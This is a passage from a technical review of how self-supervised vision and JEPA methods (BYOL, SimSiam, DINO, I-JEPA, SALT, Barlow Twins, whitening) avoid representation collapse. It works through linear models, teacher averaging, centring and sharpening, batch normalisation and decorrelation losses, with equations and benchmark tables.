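Every positive $w$ below 0.72 now grows, so the threshold at 0.117 is gone and collapse is unstable, as Grill and colleagues had hoped. Raising the weight decay lowers the final value without creating a new threshold, as long as $h$ stays below 1. In Halvagal and colleagues' experiments on real images, stronger weight decay reduced the number of sizeable directions with DirectPred but shrank all directions together with IsoLoss.

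They also tested whether IsoLoss makes a moving-average teacher unnecessary. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for a ResNet-18 on four sets of small photographs.

| Method | Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectPred | yes | 92.0% | 66.6% | 88.8% | 40.1% |
| DirectPred | no | 12.1% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| IsoLoss | yes | 91.5% | 69.0% | 89.0% | 44.8% |
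| IsoLoss | no | 91.5% | 64.3% | 87.4% | 40.4% |
| BYOL | yes | 92.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% | 38.3% |

DirectPred failed almost completely without a teacher. IsoLoss still worked but lost up to 4.7 points. BYOL with its trained two-layer predictor outperformed both on three of the four datasets, so the linear theory doesn't account for everything a nonlinear predictor contributes.

### Drive against decay

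In a JEPA, the encoder usually sees only part of the input while the target network sees all of it, so the two views are not equally noisy copies. *Drive vs. Decay* adapts the linear model to this case. It treats the predictor as given and examines whether the encoder's weights grow when they are close to zero.

Let $w$ be the encoder's weight in one direction and $w'$ the teacher's. The predictor has strength $p$, the visible part of the input has variance $a$ in this direction, and its covariance with the full input is $c$. Near zero the weights follow

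$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \gamma w' - \sigma w, \qquad \frac{dw'}{dt} = \beta\,(w - w')$$

$$\gamma = cp, \qquad \sigma = ap^2$$

The *drive* $\gamma$ comes from the targets and makes the encoder's weight grow. The *decay* $\sigma$ shrinks it and comes from the size of the network's own predictions. It is separate from weight decay. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the teacher follows the encoder. Their ratio is

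$$\mu = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma} = \frac{c}{a} \cdot \frac{1}{p}$$

The direction grows if $\mu$ is above 1 and collapses if it is below 1. The first factor equals Littwin and colleagues' regression coefficient and depends only on the data and the masking, while the second depends only on the predictor. When the predictor is a matrix, and when the loss also masks parts of the target's output, the second factor becomes a ratio of eigenvalues.

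In the running example $c/a$ is 0.8, so without weight decay a direction grows if $p$ is below 0.8. With weight decay the requirement is stricter:

$$\mu > 1 + \frac{h}{\sigma}$$

In the worked example, the learned state has $p = 0.683$, so $\sigma = 1.25 \times 0.683^2 = 0.583$ and $\mu = 0.8/0.683 = 1.17$. The right side is $1 + 0.1/0.583$, which is also 1.17. The two sides are equal, as they should be when the encoder's weight neither grows nor shrinks.

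| $p$ | $\mu$ | Required, $1 + h/\sigma$ | Encoder's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.0 | 33.0 | shrinks |
| 0.117 | 6.83 | 6.83 | stays the same |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | grows |
| 0.683 | 1.17 | 1.17 | stays the same |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.10 | shrinks |

*Drive vs. Decay* recommends starting with a small predictor because that raises $\mu$. The first row shows that the predictor can start too small when there is weight decay. In the paper's runs on tabular data, weight decay was only 0.00001, so this lower limit probably had little effect.

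The criterion also describes only the start of training. If $w$ begins at 0.01 and $p$ at 0.5, then $\mu$ is 1.6 and the requirement is 1.32, so the encoder's weight grows at first. But the loss gradient on the predictor is proportional to $w^2$, which is tiny, so weight decay shrinks $p$ almost unopposed. By the time $p$ has fallen to 0.117, $w$ has reached only about 0.025, and from then on both shrink to zero. Collapse can therefore be unstable for a predictor of fixed strength but stable once weight decay acts on the predictor too, so Tian and colleagues' model and the newer criterion don't contradict each other.

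The teacher's speed $\beta$ does not change which directions grow. With $p = 0.4$ and no weight decay, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\mu$ is 2. The growth rate is then 0.2 if the teacher copies the encoder instantly, 0.148 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.009 for $\beta = 0.01$. A slow teacher delays both growth where $\mu$ is above 1 and collapse where $\mu$ is below 1.

Tian and colleagues reached a different conclusion about slow teachers. They assumed that the teacher's weights equal the encoder's weights times a factor $\tau$, which is small while the encoder grows quickly and approaches 1 later. In the worked example, $\tau = 0.8$ raises the threshold from 0.117 to 0.170 and lowers the learned state from 0.683 to 0.470. They argue that a slow teacher works like a curriculum, setting a modest goal at first and raising it over time, but can also trap more directions in collapse. *Drive vs. Decay* tracks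 the teacher's weights separately, so it doesn't need $\tau$, but its conclusion holds only near collapse.

### Counting the directions that grow

A network has many data and predictor directions, and each combination of the two has its own $\mu$. *Drive vs. Decay* counts the combinations with $\mu$ above 1 and uses them to bound the rank of the growing part of the encoder. For example, suppose three data directions have factors 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, and two predictor directions have factors 2 and 0.8. Four of the six products exceed 1. They involve all three data directions but only two predictor directions, so the growing part has rank at most 2.

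This calculation requires the data matrices to share one set of eigenvectors and the predictor matrices to share another. The paper calls this *approximate spectral decoupling*. This condition is plausible when masking is mild and the predictor's weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, but real data satisfy it only approximately.

The researchers tested the limit on three public datasets of tables, helena, aloi and jannis, using JEPAs that predict the embedding of a full row from some of its columns. They trained 810 small networks with linear encoders, varying the masking and the initial size of the predictor. The correlation between the predicted limit and the measured effective rank was 0.91 on both helena and aloi, and 0.62 on jannis. They attribute the weaker correlation on jannis to several of its largest eigenvalues being nearly equal, which makes individual directions hard to tell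 apart.

As the theory predicts, accuracy also fell with larger initial predictors. When most columns were visible, the average score, normalised within each dataset, dropped from 0.87 with small predictors to 0.59 with large ones.

The starting value of $\mu$ was a poor guide to accuracy when the amount of masking varied. Among networks with small predictors, the median starting $\mu$ was 2.46 with few columns visible, 2.71 with a medium number and 1.76 with many, and the corresponding scores were 0.51, 0.74 and 0.87. The networks that saw the most columns scored highest despite having the lowest median $\mu$, so masking must affect what the network learns in ways that the starting $\mu$ doesn't measure.

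### A predictor that starts near the identity

The theory also shows when a predictor should start close to the identity, passing embeddings through almost unchanged. With an exact identity predictor, $p = 1$ and $\mu$ equals the data factor $c/a$. For two equally noisy views this factor is $1/(1+s)$, which is always below 1, so every direction shrinks. This agrees with the finding that networks without a predictor collapse.

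With masked inputs the factor can be above 1. Suppose a mask keeps each column of a table with probability $k$ and every column has variance 1. In a direction where the full data have variance $v$, the factor is

$$\frac{c}{a} = \frac{v}{kv + 1 - k}$$

With half the columns visible, the factor is 1.5 for a direction with $v = 3$, which many columns share, and 0.67 for a direction with $v = 0.5$. A predictor near the identity therefore lets the shared directions grow and suppresses the others.

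*Drive vs. Decay* uses this idea in ResidualPred, a predictor built as a transformer. A transformer cuts an input into pieces and updates each piece's vector with a weighted mixture of all pieces. In a standard transformer, these weights, called attention weights, start out nearly uniform, which blurs the pieces together. ResidualPred adds a large constant, such as 10, to each piece's score for itself before computing the weights, so at first each piece attends almost only to itself. The predictor can then learn to mix pieces during training.

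The main test on images was an ImageNet pilot that trained I-JEPA with a small vision transformer for 30 epochs. The table shows averages over five runs. SIGReg, LeJEPA's penalty, pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution.

| Method | Linear probe | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 25.2% | 107 |
| I-JEPA with SIGReg | 29.2% | 186 |
| I-JEPA with ResidualPred | 31.7% | 189 |
| I-JEPA with both | 32.2% | 207 |

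ResidualPred added 6.5 points, more than SIGReg did, and combining the two added only another half point. ResidualPred also improved I-JEPA by about 4 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and by 5.6 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

These accuracies are low compared with the 74.3% that BYOL reached with a ResNet-50, mainly because the pilot used small networks, a short schedule and mostly small, 128-pixel images. ResidualPred's advantage shrank when the researchers tripled the schedule to 90 epochs, and they did not test I-JEPA's full published recipe. The method may therefore mostly speed up early learning, and a long run might reach the same accuracy without it.

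The experiments also only partly confirm that ResidualPred works by raising $\mu$. On images, $\mu$ estimated at initialisation did not distinguish ResidualPred from the standard predictor. After the researchers trained only the predictor for a few steps, the estimated drive was higher with ResidualPred in all nine comparisons. When they froze ResidualPred at its starting weights, the embeddings collapsed and the whole gain disappeared. Starting near the identity therefore helps only if the predictor can still learn, and the linear theory does not describe that learning because it holds the predictor fixed.

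## Slow-moving teachers, centring and batch normalisation

In the linear models, the predictor is the main reason that training avoids collapse, but DINO learns good features without one. It relies on a slow-moving teacher and on two adjustments to the teacher's output, called centring and sharpening. BYOL has a predictor, but some researchers have argued that it avoids collapse mainly because of batch normalisation, a standard layer in convolutional networks.

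### The moving-average teacher

The update rule $\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1-m)\,\theta$ makes the teacher's weights $\xi$ an average of all past versions of the online network's weights $\theta$, in which the version from $k$ steps ago has weight $(1-m)m^k$. The average has an effective window of roughly $1/(1-m)$ steps. For $m = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, about a third of an epoch at BYOL's batch size.

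Grill and colleagues trained BYOL for 300 epochs on ImageNet with different values of $m$. The table gives the starting value of $m$, which rose towards 1 during training except when the teacher was frozen.

| Starting value of $m$ | Reach of the average | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 68.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 72.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 69.8% |
| 1 (teacher frozen at random weights) | never changes | 18.8% |

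With a frozen teacher, a constant output no longer minimises the loss. If the online network predicts the same vector $c$ for every image, its squared error is at least the variance of the targets $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - t \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \mathbb{E}[t] \rVert^2$$

Even a random network's output depends on the image, so the right side is above zero, and the online network has to extract information from the image to get below it. This is how a teacher that scored 1.4% could produce a network that scored 18.8%. Learning stops early because the loss doesn't reward distinctions the random teacher doesn't make.

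A moving average allows the targets to improve but removes this guarantee. If the online network's outputs bunch together, the teacher's outputs follow after a delay, and the variance on the right side shrinks. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* argues that image JEPAs resist collapse under the same condition, because the loss penalises a constant encoder output only while the targets vary in ways their position in the image doesn't explain.

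Several experiments confirm that a moving-average teacher is not enough to prevent collapse. BYOL scored 0.2% with the teacher but without its predictor. *CAPE* (2026), a model that predicts how a scene changes after an action, normally uses negative pairs. When its developers replaced them with a moving-average teacher, the embeddings collapsed quickly. They suspect that the predictor learned to ignore the action and output a nearly static vector, which easily matches a slowly changing target. They give no figures for this test, so it is hard to judge how much tuning might have helped. Mo and Tong (2024), cited by Guetschel and colleagues, found that I-JEPA's moving-average teacher alone does not reliably prevent complete collapse.

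The teacher is not necessary either, since SimSiam works without one. A penalty on the embeddings can also replace it. *HEPA* (2026), which predicts events in time series, normally uses the same weights in both branches and prevents collapse with the SIGReg penalty. On 12 datasets, this did better than a moving-average teacher on six, worse on four and equally well on two, and no difference exceeded 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the penalty has to act on the encoder's output. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds a penalty to I-JEPA that restricts a random variable the predictor receives, so the paper keeps the moving-average teacher.

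The teacher reliably improves the features. Adding one to SimCLR, where negative pairs already prevent collapse, raised accuracy from 69.4% to 70.7%. In DINO, the teacher classifies images better than the student throughout training, so the student learns from targets that are better than its own output. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) compares the teacher to an ensemble, because averaging the weights of many versions of a network often gives a better network than any one of them. This explanation may not extend to BYOL, because earlier work with moving-average teachers had not found that the teacher outperformed the student. For BYOL, the better-supported explanation is that slowly changing targets help the predictor keep up.

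### Frozen teachers in recent JEPAs

A frozen teacher gives poor results if its weights are random, but they need not be. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained video networks in two stages, using a method called SALT.

1. Train a teacher to reconstruct the hidden parts of videos pixel by pixel. A constant output can't solve this task, so the teacher doesn't collapse.
2. Freeze the teacher, then train a student and a predictor to predict the teacher's embeddings of the hidden parts, as in V-JEPA.

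The table compares SALT with V-JEPA 2, which has a moving-average teacher, after training on the same 3.6 million videos. Each score is the accuracy of a small classifier trained on frozen features. Something-Something v2 tests recognition of movements, and Kinetics-400 depends more on what objects and scenes look like.

| Student's weights | Method | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
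| 300 million | V-JEPA 2 | 68.2% | 83.8% |
| 300 million | SALT | 74.9% | 85.4% |
| 600 million | V-JEPA 2 | 73.4% | 84.6% |
| 600 million | SALT | 75.4% | 86.0% |

In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training steps, counting both of SALT's stages, SALT scored 2.3 points higher on average over six benchmarks. SALT's lead is smaller over the published V-JEPA 2 networks, which were trained on 22 million videos. The published network with 300 million weights scored 73.7% on Something-Something v2, so part of V-JEPA 2's deficit in the table probably comes from the smaller training set used there.

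A teacher with only 300 million weights was enough to train a student with 2 billion, which reached 87.2% on Kinetics-400. For the student with 600 million weights, using the small teacher helped cut total computation by about 40% compared with V-JEPA 2. When Li and colleagues trained teachers on six collections of data, every student outperformed its teacher.

Fixed targets also make the loss more informative. With a moving teacher, the loss can fall because the student has improved or because the targets have become easier to predict. In SALT, it can fall only because the student predicts the targets better. The student's loss there explained 95% of the differences in accuracy between checkpoints trained with the same teacher. Neither the teacher's own loss nor the effective rank of its embeddings predicted how good the student would be.

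In *US-JEPA*, Radhachandran, Ivezić and colleagues (2026) applied SALT to ultrasound images, where random speckle makes pixels a poor target. They chose a frozen teacher because moving-average teachers take a lot of compute and are sensitive to their settings. The teacher is an existing ultrasound model, and the student learned from about 5.1 million frames. In linear probes on eight diagnostic tasks, the student matched or outperformed other ultrasound and general image models.

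These results show that a teacher does not have to change during training, but some other method still has to train the teacher without collapse.

### Why DINO needs both centring and sharpening

DINO's student and teacher have the same layers, and each outputs $K$ numbers per view, 65,536 by default. A softmax turns the student's outputs $g_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_s^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau_s)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j/\tau_s)}$$

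The temperature $\tau_s$ is 0.1. The teacher's probabilities $P_t$ come from the same formula with two changes. *Centring* subtracts a vector $c$ from the teacher's outputs, where $c$ is a moving average of those outputs over past batches. *Sharpening* uses a lower temperature $\tau_t$, between 0.04 and 0.07, which concentrates the probability on fewer outputs.

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for a different view of the same image. The loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

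$$H(P_t, P_s) = h(P_t) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_s)$$

The entropy $h(P_t)$ is 0 if the teacher puts all its probability on one output and $\log K$, about 11.1, if it spreads the probability evenly over all $K$ outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero if they match. Because of the stop-gradient, the student's updates can reduce only the divergence.

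Caron and colleagues removed centring and sharpening one at a time and tracked the two parts of the loss, the teacher's entropy and the KL divergence between teacher and student. The divergence fell to zero in both cases, which indicates a constant output. Without centring, the entropy fell to 0 because the teacher assigned every image to the same output. Without sharpening, it rose to $\log K$ because every image got uniform probabilities. Uniform collapse leaves the loss at about 11.1, far above its minimum, so a high loss does not rule out collapse in DINO.

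The one-weight example shows where these two outcomes come from. Suppose the network has two outputs that differ by $wx + b$, where $w$ carries information about the image and $b$ is a preference for one output that all images share. As before, the image content has variance 1 and each view adds noise of variance $s$. If the teacher has the same weights as the student and the probabilities are close to uniform, gradient descent without centring changes $w$ and $b$ at rates proportional to

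$$w\left(\frac{1}{\tau_t} - \frac{1+s}{\tau_s}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad b\left(\frac{1}{\tau_t} - \frac{1}{\tau_s}\right)$$

Centring removes $b$ from the targets, which changes the rate of $b$ to $-b/\tau_s$. The table gives the growth rates for $s = 0.25$ and $\tau_s = 0.1$, using $\tau_t = 0.04$ with sharpening and $\tau_t = 0.1$ without.

| Teacher's output | Image content $w$ | Shared preference $b$ |
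|---|---|---|
| Centred and sharpened | +12.5 | −10 |
| Sharpened only | +12.5 | +15 |
| Centred only | −2.5 | −10 |

Without centring, the shared preference grows faster than the image content, because it is the same in both views and noise doesn't weaken it. The preference eventually determines the output for every image. Without sharpening, the image content shrinks just as it does in a network with a stop-gradient and no predictor, and the probabilities approach a uniform distribution.

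The first rate also suggests why DINO needs no predictor. With $p = \tau_t/\tau_s$, the image content grows when $p < 1/(1+s)$, the same condition as for a predictor of strength $p$ in the earlier example. So when the probabilities are close to uniform, sharpening acts like a fixed predictor that is weak enough to let the encoder grow. When Caron and colleagues added a real predictor, DINO's linear-probe accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.6%.

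In this example, sharpening works only if $\tau_t$ is below $0.1/1.25 = 0.08$. Caron and colleagues found a similar limit, with the loss settling at $\log K$ when the teacher temperature was above 0.06 from the start. They could reach 0.07 by starting at 0.04 and raising the temperature over the first 30 epochs, so the risk of collapse seems greatest while the probabilities are still close to uniform.

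Centring fails if the centre updates too slowly. When the centre kept 99% of its old value at each step, DINO reached 69.4% accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, but at 99.9% DINO collapsed. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) measured the length of the centre vector on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without centring, the vector grew rapidly as the network collapsed, which fits the runaway shared preference in the table.

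Centring can replace BYOL's predictor. BYOL with centring but no predictor or batch normalisation reached 52.6%, compared with 71.4% for full BYOL on the same vision transformer and 0.1% for BYOL without a predictor. The centred version used no sharpening, but BYOL scales its targets to length one, which probably has a similar effect because it enlarges any differences that remain after centring.

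### Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing and the slow teacher

DINO's centring also depends on the slow teacher. Caron and colleagues replaced the moving-average teacher with an exact copy of the student behind a stop-gradient, and tested other operations on the teacher's output. The table shows linear-probe accuracy after 300 epochs with a small vision transformer.

| Operation on the teacher's output | Moving-average teacher | Copy of the student |
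|---|---|---|
| Centring | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Softmax over the batch | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing | 76.0% | 71.8% |

*Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing* spreads the images in a batch equally across all outputs. DINO's outputs are scores against $K$ prototypes, so the teacher in effect sorts images into clusters. Suppose image A has weights of 8 and 2 on prototypes 1 and 2, and image B has weights of 6 and 4. Prototype 1 has the larger weight for both images.

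1. Divide each weight by the prototype's total, which is 14 for prototype 1 and 6 for prototype 2. Image A now has 0.57 and 0.33, and image B has 0.43 and 0.67.
2. Divide each weight by the image's total, so that every image's weights add up to one. Image A ends with 0.63 and 0.37, and image B with 0.39 and 0.61.

Image B has switched to prototype 2 because image A matched prototype 1 more strongly. Repeating the two steps brings the prototypes' totals closer together. The softmax over the batch in the table is one round of this procedure.

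The one-weight calculation does not predict the 0.1% for centring with a copied teacher, because it already assumes identical weights. One possible reason for the result is that the centre, which averages over past batches, lags behind a teacher that changes at every step. Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing uses the current batch instead. The teacher's delay also matters. A teacher copied from the student one step earlier collapsed, but one copied from the previous epoch reached 66.6% with a nearest-neighbour classifier, against 72.8% for the moving average.

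DINO needs a slow-moving teacher when it uses centring, but not when it uses stronger balancing. Even with stronger balancing, replacing the teacher with a copy of the student lowered the score by about four points.

*On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* shows that one round of Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing is the same as subtracting the logarithm of each prototype's average probability in the batch. A variant of centring subtracts a moving average of the same quantity, so the two methods differ only in which images they average over.

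DINOv2, DINO's successor, replaced centring with Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing, and newer methods have done the same. In *dIon Fragmentation-Based Invariance for Self-Supervised Learning of Tandem Mass Spectra*, Nilsson, Lapin and colleagues (2026) combine this balancing with a low teacher temperature and a moving-average teacher to learn from measurements of protein fragments. They had to tune the temperature and the averaging rate to make training stable, and they warn that stable training does not guarantee useful features.

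### Equal-sized clusters and duplicate prototypes

Centring and balancing both push the network to use all its prototypes equally often. This suits ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes have similar numbers of photographs. Most natural collections contain a few very common classes and many rare ones, so the same pressure can split common classes and merge rare ones. At least one method in the DINO family therefore assumes a power-law distribution of cluster sizes.

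A network can also satisfy the equal-use rule without forming equal clusters. Suppose half of all images show dogs, a quarter show cats and a quarter show birds, and the network has four prototypes. If two identical prototypes represent dogs and the other two represent cats and birds, each prototype receives a quarter of the images, but there are only three clusters. *On Partial Prototype Collapse* gives this explanation for the duplicate prototypes in trained networks. Consistent with it, prototypes with more duplicates tend to receive more images.

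| Method | Training data | Prototypes | Distinct prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO variant, small transformer | ImageNet | 65,536 | 1,157 |
| DINO variant, base transformer | ImageNet | 65,536 | 939 |
| iBOT, base transformer | ImageNet | 8,192 | 875 |
| MSN | iNaturalist | 8,142 | 3,363 |

iBOT extends DINO with a loss on hidden image patches, and MSN matches a masked view to an unmasked one. The two DINO variants and iBOT end up with roughly a thousand distinct prototypes whether they start with 8,192 or 65,536, so the number of prototypes that a researcher chooses barely controls how finely the network sorts images.

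The paper's remedy is a penalty on prototypes that lie close together:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from prototype $k$ to its nearest neighbour. On ImageNet the penalty helped when few labels were available but made little difference with all of them, and it tended to reduce accuracy on other datasets. On iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs in which some species are far more common than others, it clearly improved classification without that cost. Partial prototype collapse therefore seems to matter most when the data are uneven and the classes are fine-grained.

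### Does batch normalisation supply hidden negative pairs?

Batch normalisation rescales each channel using statistics from the whole batch, so one image's output depends on the other images. If BYOL uses this dependence to compare images, it may be relying on negative pairs implicitly.

Abe Fetterman and Josh Albrecht made this argument in *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020), a blog post for the AI company Imbue. When they reimplemented BYOL, they accidentally left batch normalisation out of the projector and predictor, and the network did no better than a random one. They then trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10 for ten epochs with different combinations of normalisation in the projector and predictor.

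| Normalisation in the projector | Normalisation in the predictor | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Batch | 57.7% |
| Batch | None | 55.3% |
| None | Batch | 48.0% |
| Layer | Layer | 29.4% |
| None | None | 28.3% |
| Random network, no training | | 28.8% |

Layer normalisation rescales the channels of each image separately, so its failure suggested that batch normalisation prevented collapse by using the other images in the batch. Consistent with this, embeddings of different images had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 without normalisation, which is collapse. With batch normalisation, the similarity was 0.88 for positive pairs and 0.27 for negative pairs.

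Fetterman and Albrecht conclude that batch normalisation removes what all images in the batch have in common, so BYOL in effect learns how each image differs from the average image. They compare this to contrasting an image with many others. They also report that BYOL could learn without batch normalisation if they added weight decay or switched to LARS, the optimiser in the original BYOL paper, but they regard these as weaker protections that need careful tuning.

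However, their experiments don't separate two effects of batch normalisation. It mixes information across the batch, and it keeps the size of each layer's output in a sensible range, which makes deep networks easier to train.

*BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020) tested the role of normalisation on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. BYOL without any normalisation scored 0.1%, in agreement with Fetterman and Albrecht's blog post. With layer normalisation everywhere, BYOL also scored 0.1%, while SimCLR still reached 68.0%, compared with 69.3% normally. With batch normalisation in the encoder alone, BYOL reached 72.1%. Fetterman and Albrecht had also found that normalisation in the encoder could prevent collapse, but only with longer training.

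Richemond and colleagues suspected that BYOL is unusually sensitive to poorly scaled starting weights, because a poorly scaled network also produces bad targets for itself. They tested this in two ways.

- **Better starting weights.** They passed one batch through a network with batch normalisation and recorded each layer's mean and standard deviation. They then removed the normalisation layers but kept their trainable scales and offsets, set to reproduce the recorded scaling. During training, no image could affect another's output.
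- **Other normalisation.** They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within one image, and weight standardisation, which rescales the weights instead of the outputs. Neither uses information from other images.

| BYOL version, 1,000 epochs | Uses other images in the batch | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | yes | 74.3% |
| No normalisation | no | 0.1% |
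| No normalisation, better starting weights | no | 65.7% |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation | no | 73.9% |

The 65.7% result shows that BYOL can avoid collapse without hidden negative pairs, and the 73.9% result shows that it needs them for at most a small part of its accuracy. Richemond and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and the teacher's averaging rate for the 73.9% run, so group normalisation may not work as well with BYOL's original settings. The experiments also don't rule out that batch normalisation adds some contrast in networks that use it.

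SimSiam gives a similar result. Chen and He trained it for 100 epochs on ImageNet, varying batch normalisation in the projector and predictor but keeping it in the encoder.

| Batch normalisation in projector and predictor | Linear probe |
|---|---|
| None | 34.6% |
| Hidden layers only | 67.4% |
| Hidden layers and projector output (default) | 68.1% |
| All layers, including predictor output | unstable |

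The 34.6% accuracy is low but far above the 0.1% of a collapsed network, and Chen and He attribute it to difficult optimisation. The loss in the unstable run oscillated, which is not collapse either. Since the encoder kept its batch normalisation, this experiment alone can't exclude hidden negatives. However, even with batch normalisation, SimSiam collapsed without a stop-gradient and BYOL collapsed without a predictor. Batch normalisation is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, probably because its learned offset can grow until it outweighs the differences between images.

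DINO is further evidence that batch normalisation isn't necessary to avoid collapse. Vision transformers normally contain no batch normalisation, and Caron and colleagues trained theirs without any. Adding it to the projector lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 69.7% to 68.6%. They also trained DINO with only eight images per batch and reached 35.2% after 50 epochs.

Batch normalisation seems to help BYOL and SimSiam mainly by keeping the layers' outputs well scaled. A convolutional BYOL network can collapse without this scaling, but other kinds of normalisation can also provide it.

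## Decorrelating the features: Barlow Twins, whitening and VICReg

Regularised methods such as Barlow Twins, W-MSE and VICReg rule out a constant output through the loss itself. These three use two statistics of a batch of embeddings: how much each channel varies between images, and how strongly different channels correlate.

### From Barlow's idea to a loss

Sensory signals are highly redundant. In a photograph, neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so a list of every point's brightness mostly repeats itself. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow suggested that the goal of sensory processing is to recode such input into statistically independent components.

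Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, turned this idea into a training loss. Two views of every image pass through the same encoder and projector. There is no predictor, stop-gradient or teacher, so the gradient flows through both branches. The loss uses the *cross-correlation matrix* $C$, which has one row and one column for each channel of the embedding:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^{(1)}_{b,i}\, z^{(2)}_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^{(1)}_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^{(2)}_{b,j})^2}}$$

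Here $z^{(1)}_{b,i}$ is channel $i$ for the first view of image $b$, after subtracting the channel's average over the batch. $C_{ij}$ is therefore the correlation between channel $i$ for one view and channel $j$ for the other, and lies between −1 and 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The diagonal part, the *invariance term*, reaches zero when every channel correlates perfectly across the two views. The off-diagonal part, the *redundancy reduction term*, reaches zero when different channels are uncorrelated. Zbontar and colleagues got the best results with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.005, though accuracy was not very sensitive to the exact value.

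If the output is constant, every deviation from the batch average is zero, and the formula for $C_{ij}$ divides zero by zero. Implementations usually add a small number to the denominator, which makes every correlation zero. The redundancy term is then zero, but each diagonal entry adds 1 to the loss, so a constant embedding with 8,192 channels has a loss of 8,192.

Shrinking the embeddings towards a constant doesn't lower the loss either, because the denominator cancels their size. In the one-weight example, with encoder weight $w$ and view noise of variance $s$, the correlation between the two outputs is

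$$\frac{w^2}{w^2(1+s)} = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

for every non-zero $w$. With plain squared distance the weight decayed to zero, but here the loss has no gradient on it.

### The price of duplicate channels

A weight of 0.005 has little effect in a narrow embedding but a large effect in a wide one, because the number of off-diagonal entries grows with the square of the width. Suppose an embedding has two identical channels, each of which matches perfectly across views. All four entries of $C$ are 1, so the invariance term is zero and the two off-diagonal entries add $2 \times 0.005 = 0.01$ to the loss. With 8,192 such channels, there are about 67.1 million off-diagonal entries, and the loss is about 335,500.

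| Channels | Loss of a constant output | Loss if all channels are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 256 | 326 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 20,961 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 335,503 |

With a wide projector, an embedding that repeats one feature therefore has a far higher loss than an embedding that contains no information.

Zbontar and colleagues removed each term in turn and trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs on ImageNet. The full loss gave a linear-probe accuracy of 71.4%. The invariance term alone gave 57.3%, which is surprisingly high for a loss with no explicit penalty against collapse. Dividing by the standard deviation already rules out a constant output, but many channels can still learn the same thing. The redundancy term alone gave 0.1%, because it doesn't reward the network for giving two views of an image similar embeddings.

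Barlow Twins does not benefit from the stop-gradient and predictor that BYOL and SimSiam need. Its accuracy fell to 70.5% with a stop-gradient, 70.2% with a predictor and 61.3% with both.

### Width and batch size

After 1,000 epochs, Barlow Twins reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, between SimCLR's 69.3% and BYOL's 74.3%. SimCLR and BYOL use a projector that compresses the encoder's 2,048 features into a few hundred channels or fewer, and widening it helps them little. Barlow Twins, however, improved with every increase in projector width that Zbontar and colleagues tried, up to about 16,000 channels. When they gave BYOL the same wide projector, its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 72.3%.

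Surprisingly, 8,192 channels work better than 2,048, even though the encoder supplies only 2,048 features. Zbontar and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.005 for all widths, so the pressure against duplicates grew with the number of channels, as the table above shows. This may partly explain the result. The VICReg paper gives another reason, which involves the projector's nonlinear layers.

Barlow Twins also works with small batches. Its accuracy peaked at 71.7% with a batch of 1,024 images and was almost the same with 256, whereas SimCLR loses about 4 points at that size. A batch of 256 gives only a rough estimate of each correlation. Even if all 8,192 channels were independent, chance correlations would add about 1,300 to the loss, compared with about 160 for a batch of 2,048. Identical channels would add about 335,500, so redundancy still raises the loss far more than chance does.

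Barlow Twins does depend more than BYOL on the choice of alterations. Its accuracy drops, as SimCLR's does, when researchers remove some of them.

### Whitening

Barlow Twins penalises correlated channels, so some correlation can remain. Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, remove it exactly. Their method, W-MSE, adds a fixed calculation after the projector:

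$$z = L^{-1}(v - \bar v), \qquad \Sigma = LL^\top$$

Here $v$ is the projector's output, $\bar v$ and $\Sigma$ are its mean and covariance over a batch, and $L$ is a triangular matrix computed from $\Sigma$ by Cholesky decomposition. This operation, called *whitening*, gives the channels of $z$ variance one and zero correlation, whatever the network's weights. The loss then scales $z$ to length one and measures the squared distance between positive pairs.

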